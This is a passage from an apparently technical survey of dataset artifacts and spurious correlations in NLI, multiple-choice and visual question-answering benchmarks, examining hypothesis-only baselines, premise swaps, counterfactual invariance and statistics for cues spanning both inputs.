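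Joshi and colleagues tested this on MNLI with two cues: an irrelevant "!!" added to the end of hypotheses, and high word overlap, which is a necessary cue. For each cue, they split the pairs into groups with and without it, balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. With "!!", performance was similar across groups. With overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. High-overlap pairs mostly require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while low-overlap pairs may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. The test is harsh because each model trained on only one group, but it shows why a balanced dataset may still need more examples of the rarer group.

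Erasing the cue from a model's internal representation is worse. When Joshi and colleagues erased overlap, accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap fell sharply, whereas erasing "!!" did little damage.

Necessary cues also complicate counterfactual tests. Swapping a director's name should leave the right answer unchanged, but deleting "not" often changes it. To test whether a model relies too much on "not", an experimenter has to keep the word and change its context, which introduces new material. HANS, a test set in which every hypothesis reuses the premise's words, has this problem. RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of HANS's non-entailed pairs, compared with 93.6% of the high-overlap, non-entailed pairs in MNLI. The HANS pairs contain constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so some of the errors may be due to those constructions rather than to overlap.

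### Whether the label causes the text

Counterfactual invariance is hard to check if nobody can make the edited inputs. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that an invariant model must show on ordinary examples. Checking for it requires only the model's outputs, the labels and a record of the cue. They reasoned that an invariant model can use only the part of the text that the cue doesn't affect. If we know what causes what, we can work out how that part, and so the model's output, should vary with the cue.

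Suppose first that the label causes the text, as when a reviewer forms an opinion of a film and then writes it down. The cue is the film's genre, and in the training data 80% of comedies but only 20% of horror films get good ratings. A perfect model that ignores genre will output "positive" for 80% of the comedies and 20% of the horror films. Its outputs differ between genres, and they should. What has to match is the outputs for films with the same rating:

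f(X) is independent of the cue, given the label.

Now suppose that the text causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, and the cue is the review's sentiment. Say that book reviews are all favourable and always get helpful votes, while reviews of other products are all unfavourable and get them only if they are detailed. Half of each kind are detailed. A model that goes by detail alone outputs "helpful" for half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones, so

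f(X) is independent of the cue,

without any reference to the label. The condition for film reviews would be wrong here. Among reviews that shoppers voted helpful, all the unfavourable ones are detailed but only half of the favourable ones are. A model that ignores sentiment therefore gives different outputs for the two groups, and a check within each label would count this against it.

The second condition assumes that the cue and the label share a common cause, such as the type of product. If the correlation is purely spurious and comes instead from how someone selected the examples, the check within each label applies even when the text causes the label.

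Veitch and colleagues trained BERT models with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, the label was a review's score and the cue was an artificial marker on common words such as "the". They switched the marker and measured the share of predictions that changed. The penalty within each label cut this share to 1.4%. The overall penalty got it no lower than 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty damaged accuracy. In another experiment, the model had to predict whether a product carried the tag "Clothing", and the edit swapped favourable and unfavourable adjectives. The overall penalty made the model more sensitive to this edit. In both experiments the label causes the text, so the overall penalty was the wrong one to use.

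MNLI workers also knew the label before they wrote. As the theory predicts, penalising differences within each label raised accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, but the overall penalty didn't help. The causal direction isn't always this clear. Eisenstein points out that when an annotator reads a finished text to decide its label, the text is the cause.

A model can need to read every "not" and still be invariant to negation in the sense Veitch and colleagues use, because the two papers consider different changes. One change is deleting "not" from a finished hypothesis, which often makes the label wrong. The other is changing the writer's intention to use negation, which Veitch and colleagues treat as the cue. A worker who had to write a false caption and decided against "nobody is awake" could have written "everyone is sleeping", and the label would still be contradiction.

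The causal direction also affects how well balancing works. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) added coloured noise to images of handwritten digits so that the colour usually matched the label. In this dataset, the label causes the image. A model trained on these images scored 93.7% on similar ones but 71.7% when the colour was uninformative. Balancing the training data raised the second score to 88.0%.

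For helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, balancing made accuracy steadier but left it low, at 57.4% on data like the training set and 58.3% where the cue was uninformative. Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing in this case creates a new link between the cue and the legitimate part of the text. Adding the overall penalty after balancing then removes useful information along with the cue. They recommend applying the penalty to the original data instead.

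### Why the signature doesn't prove invariance

If the causal assumptions are right, a model that lacks the signature is not invariant. A model can have the signature and still not be invariant, because the signature compares groups of outputs, while invariance concerns each input. For example, the earlier spam filter uses the line in opposite ways in short and long emails. If half of the emails are short in every combination of line and label, the filter meets both conditions, but deleting the line changes all of its predictions.

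Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the cue would change the output. For example, if a model outputs "positive" half the time whatever the cue's value, the cue may affect the output always, never, or any fraction of the time.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, among causal models with discrete variables that meet the conditions, exact invariance almost never occurs. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a model counts as a failure even if it responds to the cue on only one input in a million. They acknowledge the gap between meeting the conditions and being invariant. In their review experiments, the matching penalty did make models less sensitive to the cue, but they needed edited reviews to measure this.

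Later work doesn't always distinguish the signature from the property. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, which score answers and learn from human choices between them. The method groups answers by a cue such as length and penalises differences in score between the groups, which the paper describes as enforcing counterfactual invariance. The penalty enforces the overall condition, but that doesn't establish whether a particular answer would score higher if it were longer.

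The signature is enough for some purposes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) deals with data from several sources, where the link between source and label may change. If a model's outputs don't depend on the source among examples with the same label, and this remains true in the new data, the model's overall error rate doesn't depend on how the labels are spread across sources.

### What is left of each position

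Gardner and colleagues' argument against single-word correlations is sound advice for building tests. When β₊ and β₋ are both 0.8, a model can score 80% on the toy sentences without understanding "wasn't". When both are 0.5 and α is zero, every single-word rule scores 50%, so a model can score higher only by combining words.

It works less well as a definition of "spurious", since it puts "pizza" and "delicious" in the same class. Gardner and colleagues themselves make an exception when they examine sentences in which a phrase could attach to a verb or a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". A phrase with "of" after the verb "have" almost always attaches to the noun, but they don't count this correlation as an artifact because the grammar nearly determines the attachment. This exception is sensible, but it relies on information that isn't in the statistic.

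Schwartz and Stanovsky are right that a reader with little context needs default assumptions, but one of their examples shows how such assumptions can make a model overconfident. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The model answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for explaining its output all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the most influential words. The sentence might justify a mild leaning at most. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that can decline to answer.

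The causal definition classifies "pizza" correctly, provided that someone knows what determines the label. But a correlation doesn't have to be causal to be dependable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict one from the other quite well. Very few of the 65 papers they first reviewed used a causal definition. Researchers more often asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, would generalise, resembled human reasoning or could do harm.

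Eisenstein proposes concentrating on words that correlate with the label even though changing them wouldn't change it. This uses both methods, since counting produces the candidates and someone who knows the task removes words like "delicious". This seems the best way to use the two definitions when deciding what to repair in a dataset, although it would miss a model that relies on "delicious" and ignores "wasn't".

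It also doesn't explain why so many researchers find "not" more suspicious than an adjective. In the toy grammar, changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the sentiment, so neither definition can separate them. Eisenstein suggests that the answer may lie in comparing tasks and preferring models in which each word directly affects only a few labels.

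## Hypothesis-only baselines and swapped premises

Word counts measure one word at a time. To find out how much everything in SNLI's hypotheses reveals together, researchers train a classifier that never sees a premise. This hypothesis-only baseline is the best-known partial-input baseline, meaning a separate model trained on only part of each input. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, built one for each of ten NLI datasets. It takes three steps:

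1. Delete the premise from every example, and keep the hypothesis and its label.
2. Train a classifier on what remains.
3. Run it on new hypotheses and compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label.

The classifier in step 2 works like any other. In the version that *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses, a language model called ELECTRA turns the hypothesis into a list of numbers z. The probabilities of the three labels are then

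p̂ = softmax(Uz + c),

where U and c are weights, and softmax turns three scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Training lowers −log p̂(correct label). If the hypotheses carried no information about the labels, this classifier could do no better than the majority baseline.

Poliak and colleagues used an older neural network, from before BERT. These are five of their results:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Majority |
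|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (matched) | people wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates filled from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| DPR | a pronoun replaced by one of two nouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SICK | rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets, with the largest gain on SNLI. Poliak and colleagues expected it to do particularly well on DPR, but it learned nothing useful from that dataset. They expected this because DPR's hypotheses repeat the whole premise with the pronoun replaced by a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient".

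Datasets written by language models do worse on this check. Proebsting and Poliak trained hypothesis-only BERT classifiers on their machine-written versions of SNLI, and these reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written version. The classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, well above its score on new hypotheses written by people.

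### Why the baseline measures the dataset

A hypothesis-only score measures a classifier trained without premises. The model under study was trained on both premises and hypotheses and may have learned something else. Ten different NLI models trained on SNLI would all have the same 69% baseline, just as the odds ratio for the line above the signature was the same for both spam filters.

On SPR, the best published model that read both sentences scored 80.6%, six points below the hypothesis-only baseline. That model can't have been using all the cues to the label in the hypotheses.

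A hypothesis-only score can give a lower bound on how often a full model uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on SNLI. It reached 70% when trained on the hypothesis alone and 91% when trained on both sentences. If 70% is about the best anyone can do without the premise, the second model must be using the premise on at least 21% of the examples. It might compare the two sentences every time, or only when the hypothesis has no telltale words.

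Srikanth and Rudinger compare a hypothesis-only model to a student whose practice questions contain giveaways. If the part of each question that matters is removed, the student has to use the giveaways, but the same student might learn the subject from the complete questions. A high hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't show that a model trained with the premises relies on the same cues. A low score doesn't rule out spurious cues in the dataset either, because a cue can be split between the premise and the hypothesis.

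### Rewriting the premise by hand

Srikanth and Rudinger first compared their two models' confidence and found that the model given both sentences was usually more confident in the correct label. This is weak evidence because it again compares two separately trained models. Their second experiment tests a single model.

Two researchers took SNLI test examples that looked easy to guess because either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled them correctly. One researcher then rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypothesis. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. The other researcher labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers,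 and their labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

Swapping the premise so that the correct label changes is a sensitivity test in the sense of Feder and colleagues. The hypothesis stays the same, including any telltale words, so a model that uses only the hypothesis must give the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

There were 50 SNLI examples for each change of label:

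| Original label | New label | Model gave the new label |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |

The word-counting model, which also saw both sentences, got only 16% of the edited examples right. So the new premises hadn't introduced obvious words that gave away the new label, and RoBERTa's success on most of these examples is good evidence that it was comparing the sentences.

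Srikanth and Rudinger summarise the results as consistently above 70%. The average is 73%, but the figure in the last row is 42%. With 50 examples, sampling error could shift that figure by about 14 points either way, which still leaves it far below the others. An appendix acknowledges that this change was the hardest and that the model often kept answering "neutral".

At least two explanations are possible. The model may treat the length and added details of SNLI's neutral hypotheses as signs of "neutral", regardless of the premise. Or the examples may be harder, because a premise has to support every added detail to entail the hypothesis. The model doesn't have a general bias against "entailment", since it gave that answer for 90% of the former contradictions. Rewording the hypotheses to remove the usual neutral phrasing without changing their meaning could separate the two explanations.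 If the model then answered "entailment", the phrasing was the cause.

The other 300 of the 600 edited examples came from a related task, in which the model decides whether a new sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. Its accuracy on these edited examples was about 75%, not far below the 82% it scored on ordinary ones. On SNLI, accuracy fell further, from 91% to 73%. The paper's title is too strong for these results. The paper concludes more carefully that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring context, which still has to be tested.

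### Swapping premises at random

Deleting the premise would be quicker than editing 600 examples by hand. But Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on pairs has never seen a hypothesis alone, so its answer may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than how it treats complete pairs.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture, used this shortcut by giving the hypotheses alone to two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters. Their F1 scores, which combine how many cases of each label a model finds with how often it is right about them, fell to between 21% and 29%. Random guessing would give about 33%, so the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But a model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing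 would get an F1 of about 17%, averaged over three equally common labels, even if every hypothesis revealed its label. A classifier trained on the hypotheses would have been the right check.

Elazar and colleagues replace the premise instead of deleting it. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test works as follows:

1. Run the trained model on the dataset and keep only the pairs for which it predicts some relation, such as "entailment" or "contradiction".
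2. Keep the hypothesis, and replace the premise with one from another example drawn at random. Do this five times for each pair.
3. Report the share of swapped pairs for which the prediction changes.

For instance, the premise "The other men shuffled" entails the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around". If we replace the premise with "The dog barked", nothing follows about the men, so the right label is "neutral". A model that still outputs "entailment" is relying on the hypothesis. The test needs no human writers and no access to the model's weights.

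The same idea works for other tasks with two-part inputs. Two random questions are almost never paraphrases, and a random passage rarely answers a question written about another passage. Elazar and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets and also trained partial-input baselines on them. The table gives the range across up to twelve fine-tuned text models for the eight text-only datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Majority | Partial-input score | Predictions that changed |
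|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | NLI | 52.7% | 52.0–63.2% | 97.0–100% |
| WANLI | NLI | 48.3% | 49.0–55.7% | 97.8–99.8% |
| MNLI | NLI | 35.4% | 56.4–61.7% | 46.9–81.8% |
| PAWS | paraphrase | 55.8% | 53.9–58.6% | 78.7–100% |
| QQP | paraphrase | 63.2% | 74.3–78.8% | 97.1–99.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | reading comprehension | 33.4% | 93.5–98.5% | 97.6–99.5% |
| NewsQA | reading comprehension | 28.8% | 61.2–96.8% | 98.9–99.7% |
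| DuoRC | reading comprehension | not given | 54.0–73.2% | 96.5–98.2% |

Models nearly always respond to the swap on datasets where partial inputs reveal little about the label, such as RTE and WANLI. PAWS is a partial exception, because three of the BERT and RoBERTa models kept their answer in 14% to 21% of cases. When partial inputs reveal a lot, the baseline does not reliably predict whether a model will ignore the swapped text. Models trained on MNLI often did, while those trained on QQP and the reading datasets almost never did.

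T5-1.1-base had the lowest MNLI figure, changing its answer on only 46.9% of swapped pairs, but it had barely learned the task. It scored 60.9% with both sentences and 56.4% when trained on hypotheses alone, so the premise added only 4.5 points. The other eleven models changed their answers in 64% to 82% of cases. That range better describes competent models, but it still leaves many answers unchanged. DeBERTa-large, the most accurate model at 91.3%, kept its answer on nearly a third of the swapped pairs.

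### Correlation without reliance

The high partial-input scores on the reading datasets partly measure how easy it is to spot an answer planted in an unrelated passage. This weakens the case for treating these datasets as the best examples of a strong correlation that models don't use. A reading model answers by picking out words from a passage, so it can't answer from the question alone. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the baseline a random passage with the correct answer inserted. Finding the one phrase that doesn't belong, or the only name in the passage for a "who" question, may be easier than the real task. DeBERTa-large scored 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0 this way, compared with 89.6% with the real passages.

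QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, is a clearer example. A classifier that sees only one question of each pair can predict whether the two are paraphrases with up to 78.8% accuracy, almost 16 points above the majority baseline. But when models had called a pair a paraphrase, they changed their answer after the swap in at least 97% of cases. QQP therefore belongs in the top right cell of the earlier two-by-two table, where the data contain a correlation and the model doesn't rely on it. An analyst who had only the one-question result would have expected the models to rely on it.

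"Doesn't rely on it" here means that the cue doesn't determine the answer when all the other evidence favors a different one. Two random questions usually have nothing in common, so even a model that gave the cue some weight would probably change its answer. Two similar questions that are hard to classify would be a harder test, and the cue could still determine the answer in that case.

### Checking the test itself

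The swap only works if the new pair has the default label. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs per dataset by hand. The original answer was wrong for all 50 pairs in MNLI and for at least 49 in every other text dataset. With no failures in 50 MNLI pairs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that is too low to explain why MNLI models kept their answer so often.

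SNLI was dropped because it failed the check: only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs were neutral. Its photo captions repeatedly mention the same few kinds of people, and its annotators assumed that both sentences describe the same scene where possible. In one swapped pair, the premise describes a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard, and the hypothesis describes a person in a hat walking over rough ground with a big bag. Under that assumption, the label is "contradiction". A perfect model would therefore sometimes keep its answer after the swap, and the test would treat this as a failure.

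A model can also pass the swapped-premise test by relying on word overlap. If it answers "entailment" only when the two sentences share many words, it will change its answer after nearly every swap, because random pairs share few. Elazar and colleagues note that such a model would get an excellent score and then fail on HANS, where the words always overlap. Counting any change as a success is also too lenient, because a model that switches from "entailment" to "contradiction" has responded to the new premise but is still wrong.

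Step 1 also leaves a gap by discarding every pair that the model first labels "neutral", since the swap wouldn't change the right answer. On SNLI, Srikanth and Rudinger's model did worst on originally neutral examples whose new premise made the hypothesis true. Finding this kind of mistake, which random swaps can't do, is possible with handwritten premises because the writer chooses the new label.

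Elazar and colleagues present their results as more nuanced than the earlier paper's, which they list as finding "no reliance", but the two papers' results are more similar than their conclusions. RoBERTa followed 73% of the hand-made changes on SNLI, and most models responded to 64% to 82% of the swaps on MNLI. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the datasets differ and careful hand-made changes are harder than random swaps. In both cases, though, the models used the premise most of the time but failed to use it on a substantial minority of examples. I would not infer a difference between SNLI and MNLI models from the two titles alone.

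The swapped pairs are also useful for training. When Elazar and colleagues added them to MNLI with the label "neutral", the share of changed predictions for T5-large rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model could have achieved this by learning to recognise unrelated sentences. A test with rewritten premises that stay on topic would show whether it also stopped relying on the hypothesis in realistic cases.

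### Prompted language models

Most of these models are small by current standards, and developers fine-tuned each one on a single dataset. People now more often prompt a general language model, sometimes with a few worked examples. Elazar and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 this way. With no examples in the prompt, it changed its answer on 92.9% of the swapped MNLI pairs, but its ordinary accuracy was only 53.7%. With nine examples, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but it changed its answer on only 62.0% of the swapped pairs, so it scored better on the test set while it relied less on the premise. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen MNLI during its original training and memorized some labels. That is possible, but it doesn't by itself explain why adding examples made the problem worse.

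Prompted models can also use cues from outside the dataset. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) replaced premises with random ones so that "entail" was never the right answer. The models gave this answer more often when they classified the hypothesis alone as true based on their training data. Counting words and labels in the test dataset would not reveal this cue.

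Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, turned SNLI premises into pictures and asked GPT-4o to label the hypotheses from the pictures. GPT-4o did considerably worse on hypotheses without the usual artifacts than on hypotheses with them, as did a fine-tuned RoBERTa that read the original text. GPT-4o may be relying on these artifacts as older models did. But the two groups of hypotheses differ in other ways, and a simple measure of word overlap did better on the group without artifacts.

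### Answering without the question

The closest repetitions of this test on recent language models use multiple-choice questions and show the model only the choices. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger found that language models beat the majority baseline this way in 11 of 12 cases. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 models only the choices, and GPT-5 still got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions.

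Some of this success comes from shallow cues. Without seeing the question, a Gemini model had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It correctly picked the car engine, the one item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle. This is a counterfactual test on a single question.

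More often, the models used knowledge that the exam was meant to test. They ruled out false statements, or worked out what the question must have been. When a model's written reasoning tried to reconstruct an ARC question, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it didn't. The researchers can't rule out that the models had seen the questions before, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Even so, a high choices-only score doesn't prove that a dataset is bad. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore flags a question only if the models answer correctly from the choices alone but guess the question wrong.

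*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests whether models ignore the question even when it is given to them, using 820 questions arranged in pairs. Both questions in a pair offer the same two choices, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have different answers. A model that uses only the choices gives the same answer to both questions and gets exactly half right.

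They ran 12 models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and compared the ranking with the one on the ordinary questions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the prompt. This means that only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. The researchers conclude that no model's rank was due mainly to shortcuts in the choices. This is a fair conclusion about rank, but the ranking would also have stayed the same if all 12 models had relied on the choices to the same degree.

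Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measure something closer to the absolute amount. They take the two answers a model rates most probable and calculate how much of the first answer's lead over the second remains when they delete the question. If the lead is 3 points of log-probability with the question and 2 without it, they attribute 2 points to the choices and 1 to the question, and count the decision as driven by the choices. This was true of 20% to 60% of decisions across versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and the share was generally lower for larger models.

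That range probably overstates the problem. In the example, the question also favours the winner, so the model might have given the same answer even without a prior leaning towards the winner. Deleting the question also creates the unfamiliar input that Elazar and colleagues wanted to avoid. The paired questions avoid this because the model always gets a complete question. Reporting the share of pairs with two correct answers would also give the absolute figure that a ranking leaves out.

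### Answering without the picture

Models that answer questions about images have the same problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading image model tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is effectively a hypothesis-only baseline, and its result is very strong evidence that the benchmark's text contains clues to the answers.

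They also removed the images from six other benchmarks and found that leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio includes lucky guesses. On questions with four choices, a model that scores 50% with the image and guesses at random without it would keep half of its accuracy. GPT-5.1 also did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when it was told neither.

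Results on other benchmarks vary widely. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna's score fell from 88.4% to 54.3% without the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports losses of 34 to 61 percentage points for open models on its basic questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examines a common rule that flags a question as answerable without its image if any of five models gets it right without the image. If all five models guessed at random, the rule would flag 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 96.9%, of yes/no questions. With real models it flagged 86.2%, so it is useless for these questions. It flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

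Like a hypothesis-only baseline, the X-ray baseline can't show whether the leading models used the giveaways in the text when they also had the image. Elazar and colleagues swapped images, though with two older models. On VQA 2.0, a set of everyday questions about photos, BLIP changed its answer for 65.1% of swapped images and 89.6% of swapped questions. These figures suggest that BLIP was more attentive to the questions, although Elazar and colleagues describe the models as more attentive to the images. Some of the gap comes from the test. In 4 of 25 hand-checked image swaps, the old answer was still right, usually because the answer to a yes/no question was "no" for both photos. At that rate, a perfect model would change its answer for about 84% of swapped images, roughly 19 points more than BLIP did.

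## Labels split between two sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier can't find a cue that needs both sentences. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two versions of SNLI to show this. For the first, they copied every example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only baseline can't beat chance, while a model that reads the premise can label every example correctly. A premise-only baseline would detect this cue, so they built the second version so that neither sentence alone reveals the label.

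In the second version, each sentence starts with a code word. The premise gets A, C or E, the hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the two together determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

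Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, a premise with A is therefore followed by each label a third of the time, just like premises in general. The uncertainty about three equally likely labels is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. Knowing one code word removes none of it, and knowing both removes all of it:

I(label; premise word) = log₂3 − log₂3 = 0 bits

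I(label; both words) = log₂3 − 0 ≈ 1.58 bits

In a dataset of 900 examples, with 100 for each combination, A occurs 300 times, 100 times with each label. Its PMI and z-statistic are therefore zero, and its odds ratio is 1. The pair A and B occurs 100 times, always with entailment, so its z-statistic is 14.

If the examples contain only code words, both partial-input baselines score 33%, and a model that sees both words can score 100%. If the code words are placed before real SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only baseline gets its usual score from the ordinary artifacts. The code words don't change that score, so it can't be used to detect them.

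Models learn this sort of pattern easily when it is reliable. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted two made-up tokens into film reviews and let their order determine the label, so the presence of both tokens alone did not predict it. BERT and an older type of network trained on these reviews were right at least 99.7% of the time on new examples with the tokens, compared with 50% for models trained on the original reviews. But the planted rule had no exceptions, which is rare for natural patterns.

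### One noun from the premise

Feng and colleagues looked for such patterns in the real SNLI by giving a BERT classifier the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise.

| What the classifier was trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| hypothesis | 70.1% |
| hypothesis and the premise's last noun | 74.6% |
| both full sentences | 88.3% |

The gain of 4.5 points is 15% of the 29.9 points that the hypothesis-only model lost, and a quarter of the gap between that model and the one with both sentences. SNLI's workers wrote a hypothesis for each label for every caption, so the noun alone should be almost no help in predicting the label. The gain must come mostly from how the noun and the hypothesis combine.

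In one test example, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment". With "camera" added, the model correctly answered "contradiction". The training examples closest to this one in the model's representation were also contradictions that combined "camera" with a crying child.

Feng and colleagues call the extra information an artifact because a single noun looks useless to a person. That term probably doesn't fit all 4.5 points. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys. A train in the caption is real but incomplete evidence for that hypothesis. If the noun is "dog" and the hypothesis is about a cat, comparing the two is part of the task. The accuracy figure doesn't separate such cases from accidents of how people wrote the captions.

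It also doesn't show that ordinary SNLI models use the noun this way. A model with the full premise can use "smiling" and doesn't need to rely on "camera". One could test this by changing "smiling" to "crying" and leaving "camera" in place. The correct label would become "entailment", but a model that relies on "camera" would still predict "contradiction".

### Statistics that cover both sentences

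Dataset statistics can detect the code words. A table of premise words against hypothesis words reveals them immediately, but few analysts make one. A report that a dataset has no artifacts therefore often means only that analysts found none using single-word counts and partial-input baselines.

In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) looked for shortcuts that span both sentences. They fitted a grammar that generates a premise and its hypothesis from a single tree, with aligned word pairs such as "man/woman" as its leaves, and then measured how much information each part of the tree gives about the label. Pairs of opposite subjects, such as "man/woman" or "dog/cat", occurred in 1,235 of their SNLI training examples, and 91.1% of these were contradictions. The method needs a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of each sentence's length,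 and they had to leave out about a fifth of SNLI's examples for being too long.

They also edited examples to test whether a model relied on such word pairs. If the premise has two black dogs on a beach and the hypothesis has the dogs playing with a ball, making the ball white shouldn't produce a contradiction. BERT answered "contradiction" after such edits in 71.1% of cases, which is direct evidence that it used a pair of words split between the sentences. The figure is somewhat inflated because a case counted as an error if any one of several edits led to that answer. Adding an unrelated adjective such as "wooden" would have shown how much of the effect comes from the contrast between black and white.

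For images, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched VQA 2.0 for combinations of question words and objects in the photo that predict the answer. They found about 1.12 million rules, and about 90% of them need both the question and the photo. For example, the answer is "tennis" in 98% of the 667 training examples where the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photo contains a racket.

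The researchers then collected 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. UpDown, a widely used model, scored 33.9% on these, compared with 63.5% on the full validation set. Part of this drop may be because the collected questions have fewer yes/no answers. Individual rules give more specific evidence. One rule gives the answer "skateboarding" to certain questions about sport when the photo contains a skateboard. It matched 31 validation questions and was right on 27. UpDown and a second model gave the rule's answer on all 31, including the four where it was wrong. But the researchers picked this rule because it agreed with the models, and with a million rules to choose from, some would agree perfectly on a few dozen questions by chance.

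### How many combinations there are

Looking for larger combinations means testing far more of them. The first row of this table is for Gardner and colleagues' test of single SNLI words, and the others apply the same correction to larger combinations, ignoring word order and which sentence each word is in:

| Words combined | Possible combinations | z required | Occurrences needed if 40% have one label |
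|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | 5.0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 392 million | 6.6 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 trillion | 7.8 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 26 quadrillion | 8.9 | 3,900 |

The threshold rises slowly because the probability of a chance deviation falls quickly as the deviation gets larger. The code words would pass easily. A pair that always has the same label needs only 23 occurrences to pass, since the chance that all 23 would have that label by accident is (1/3)²³, about 1 in 94 billion.

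The main problem is detecting weak patterns. A pair whose examples have one label 40% of the time must occur nearly twice as often as a single word would to pass the statistical test, but most pairs occur far less often than either of their words. Computing time is also a limit, because there are quadrillions of combinations, too many to count one by one.

Geneticists have the same difficulty when they look for gene variants that cause disease only in combination. *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* describes a partial remedy, which is to leave out combinations too rare to pass the test whatever their labels. In SNLI, this would exclude pairs that occur fewer than about 20 times. Running fewer tests also makes the correction less severe.

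Another shortcut, combining only words that already correlate with the label individually, would miss the code words entirely. *Interaction models matter* (2024) gives a proof and experimental evidence that the equivalent shortcut in genetics may not be justified. Searching all pairs can be worthwhile despite the stricter threshold. *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association* cites earlier work in which an all-pairs search often had a better chance of finding interacting variants than testing them one at a time.

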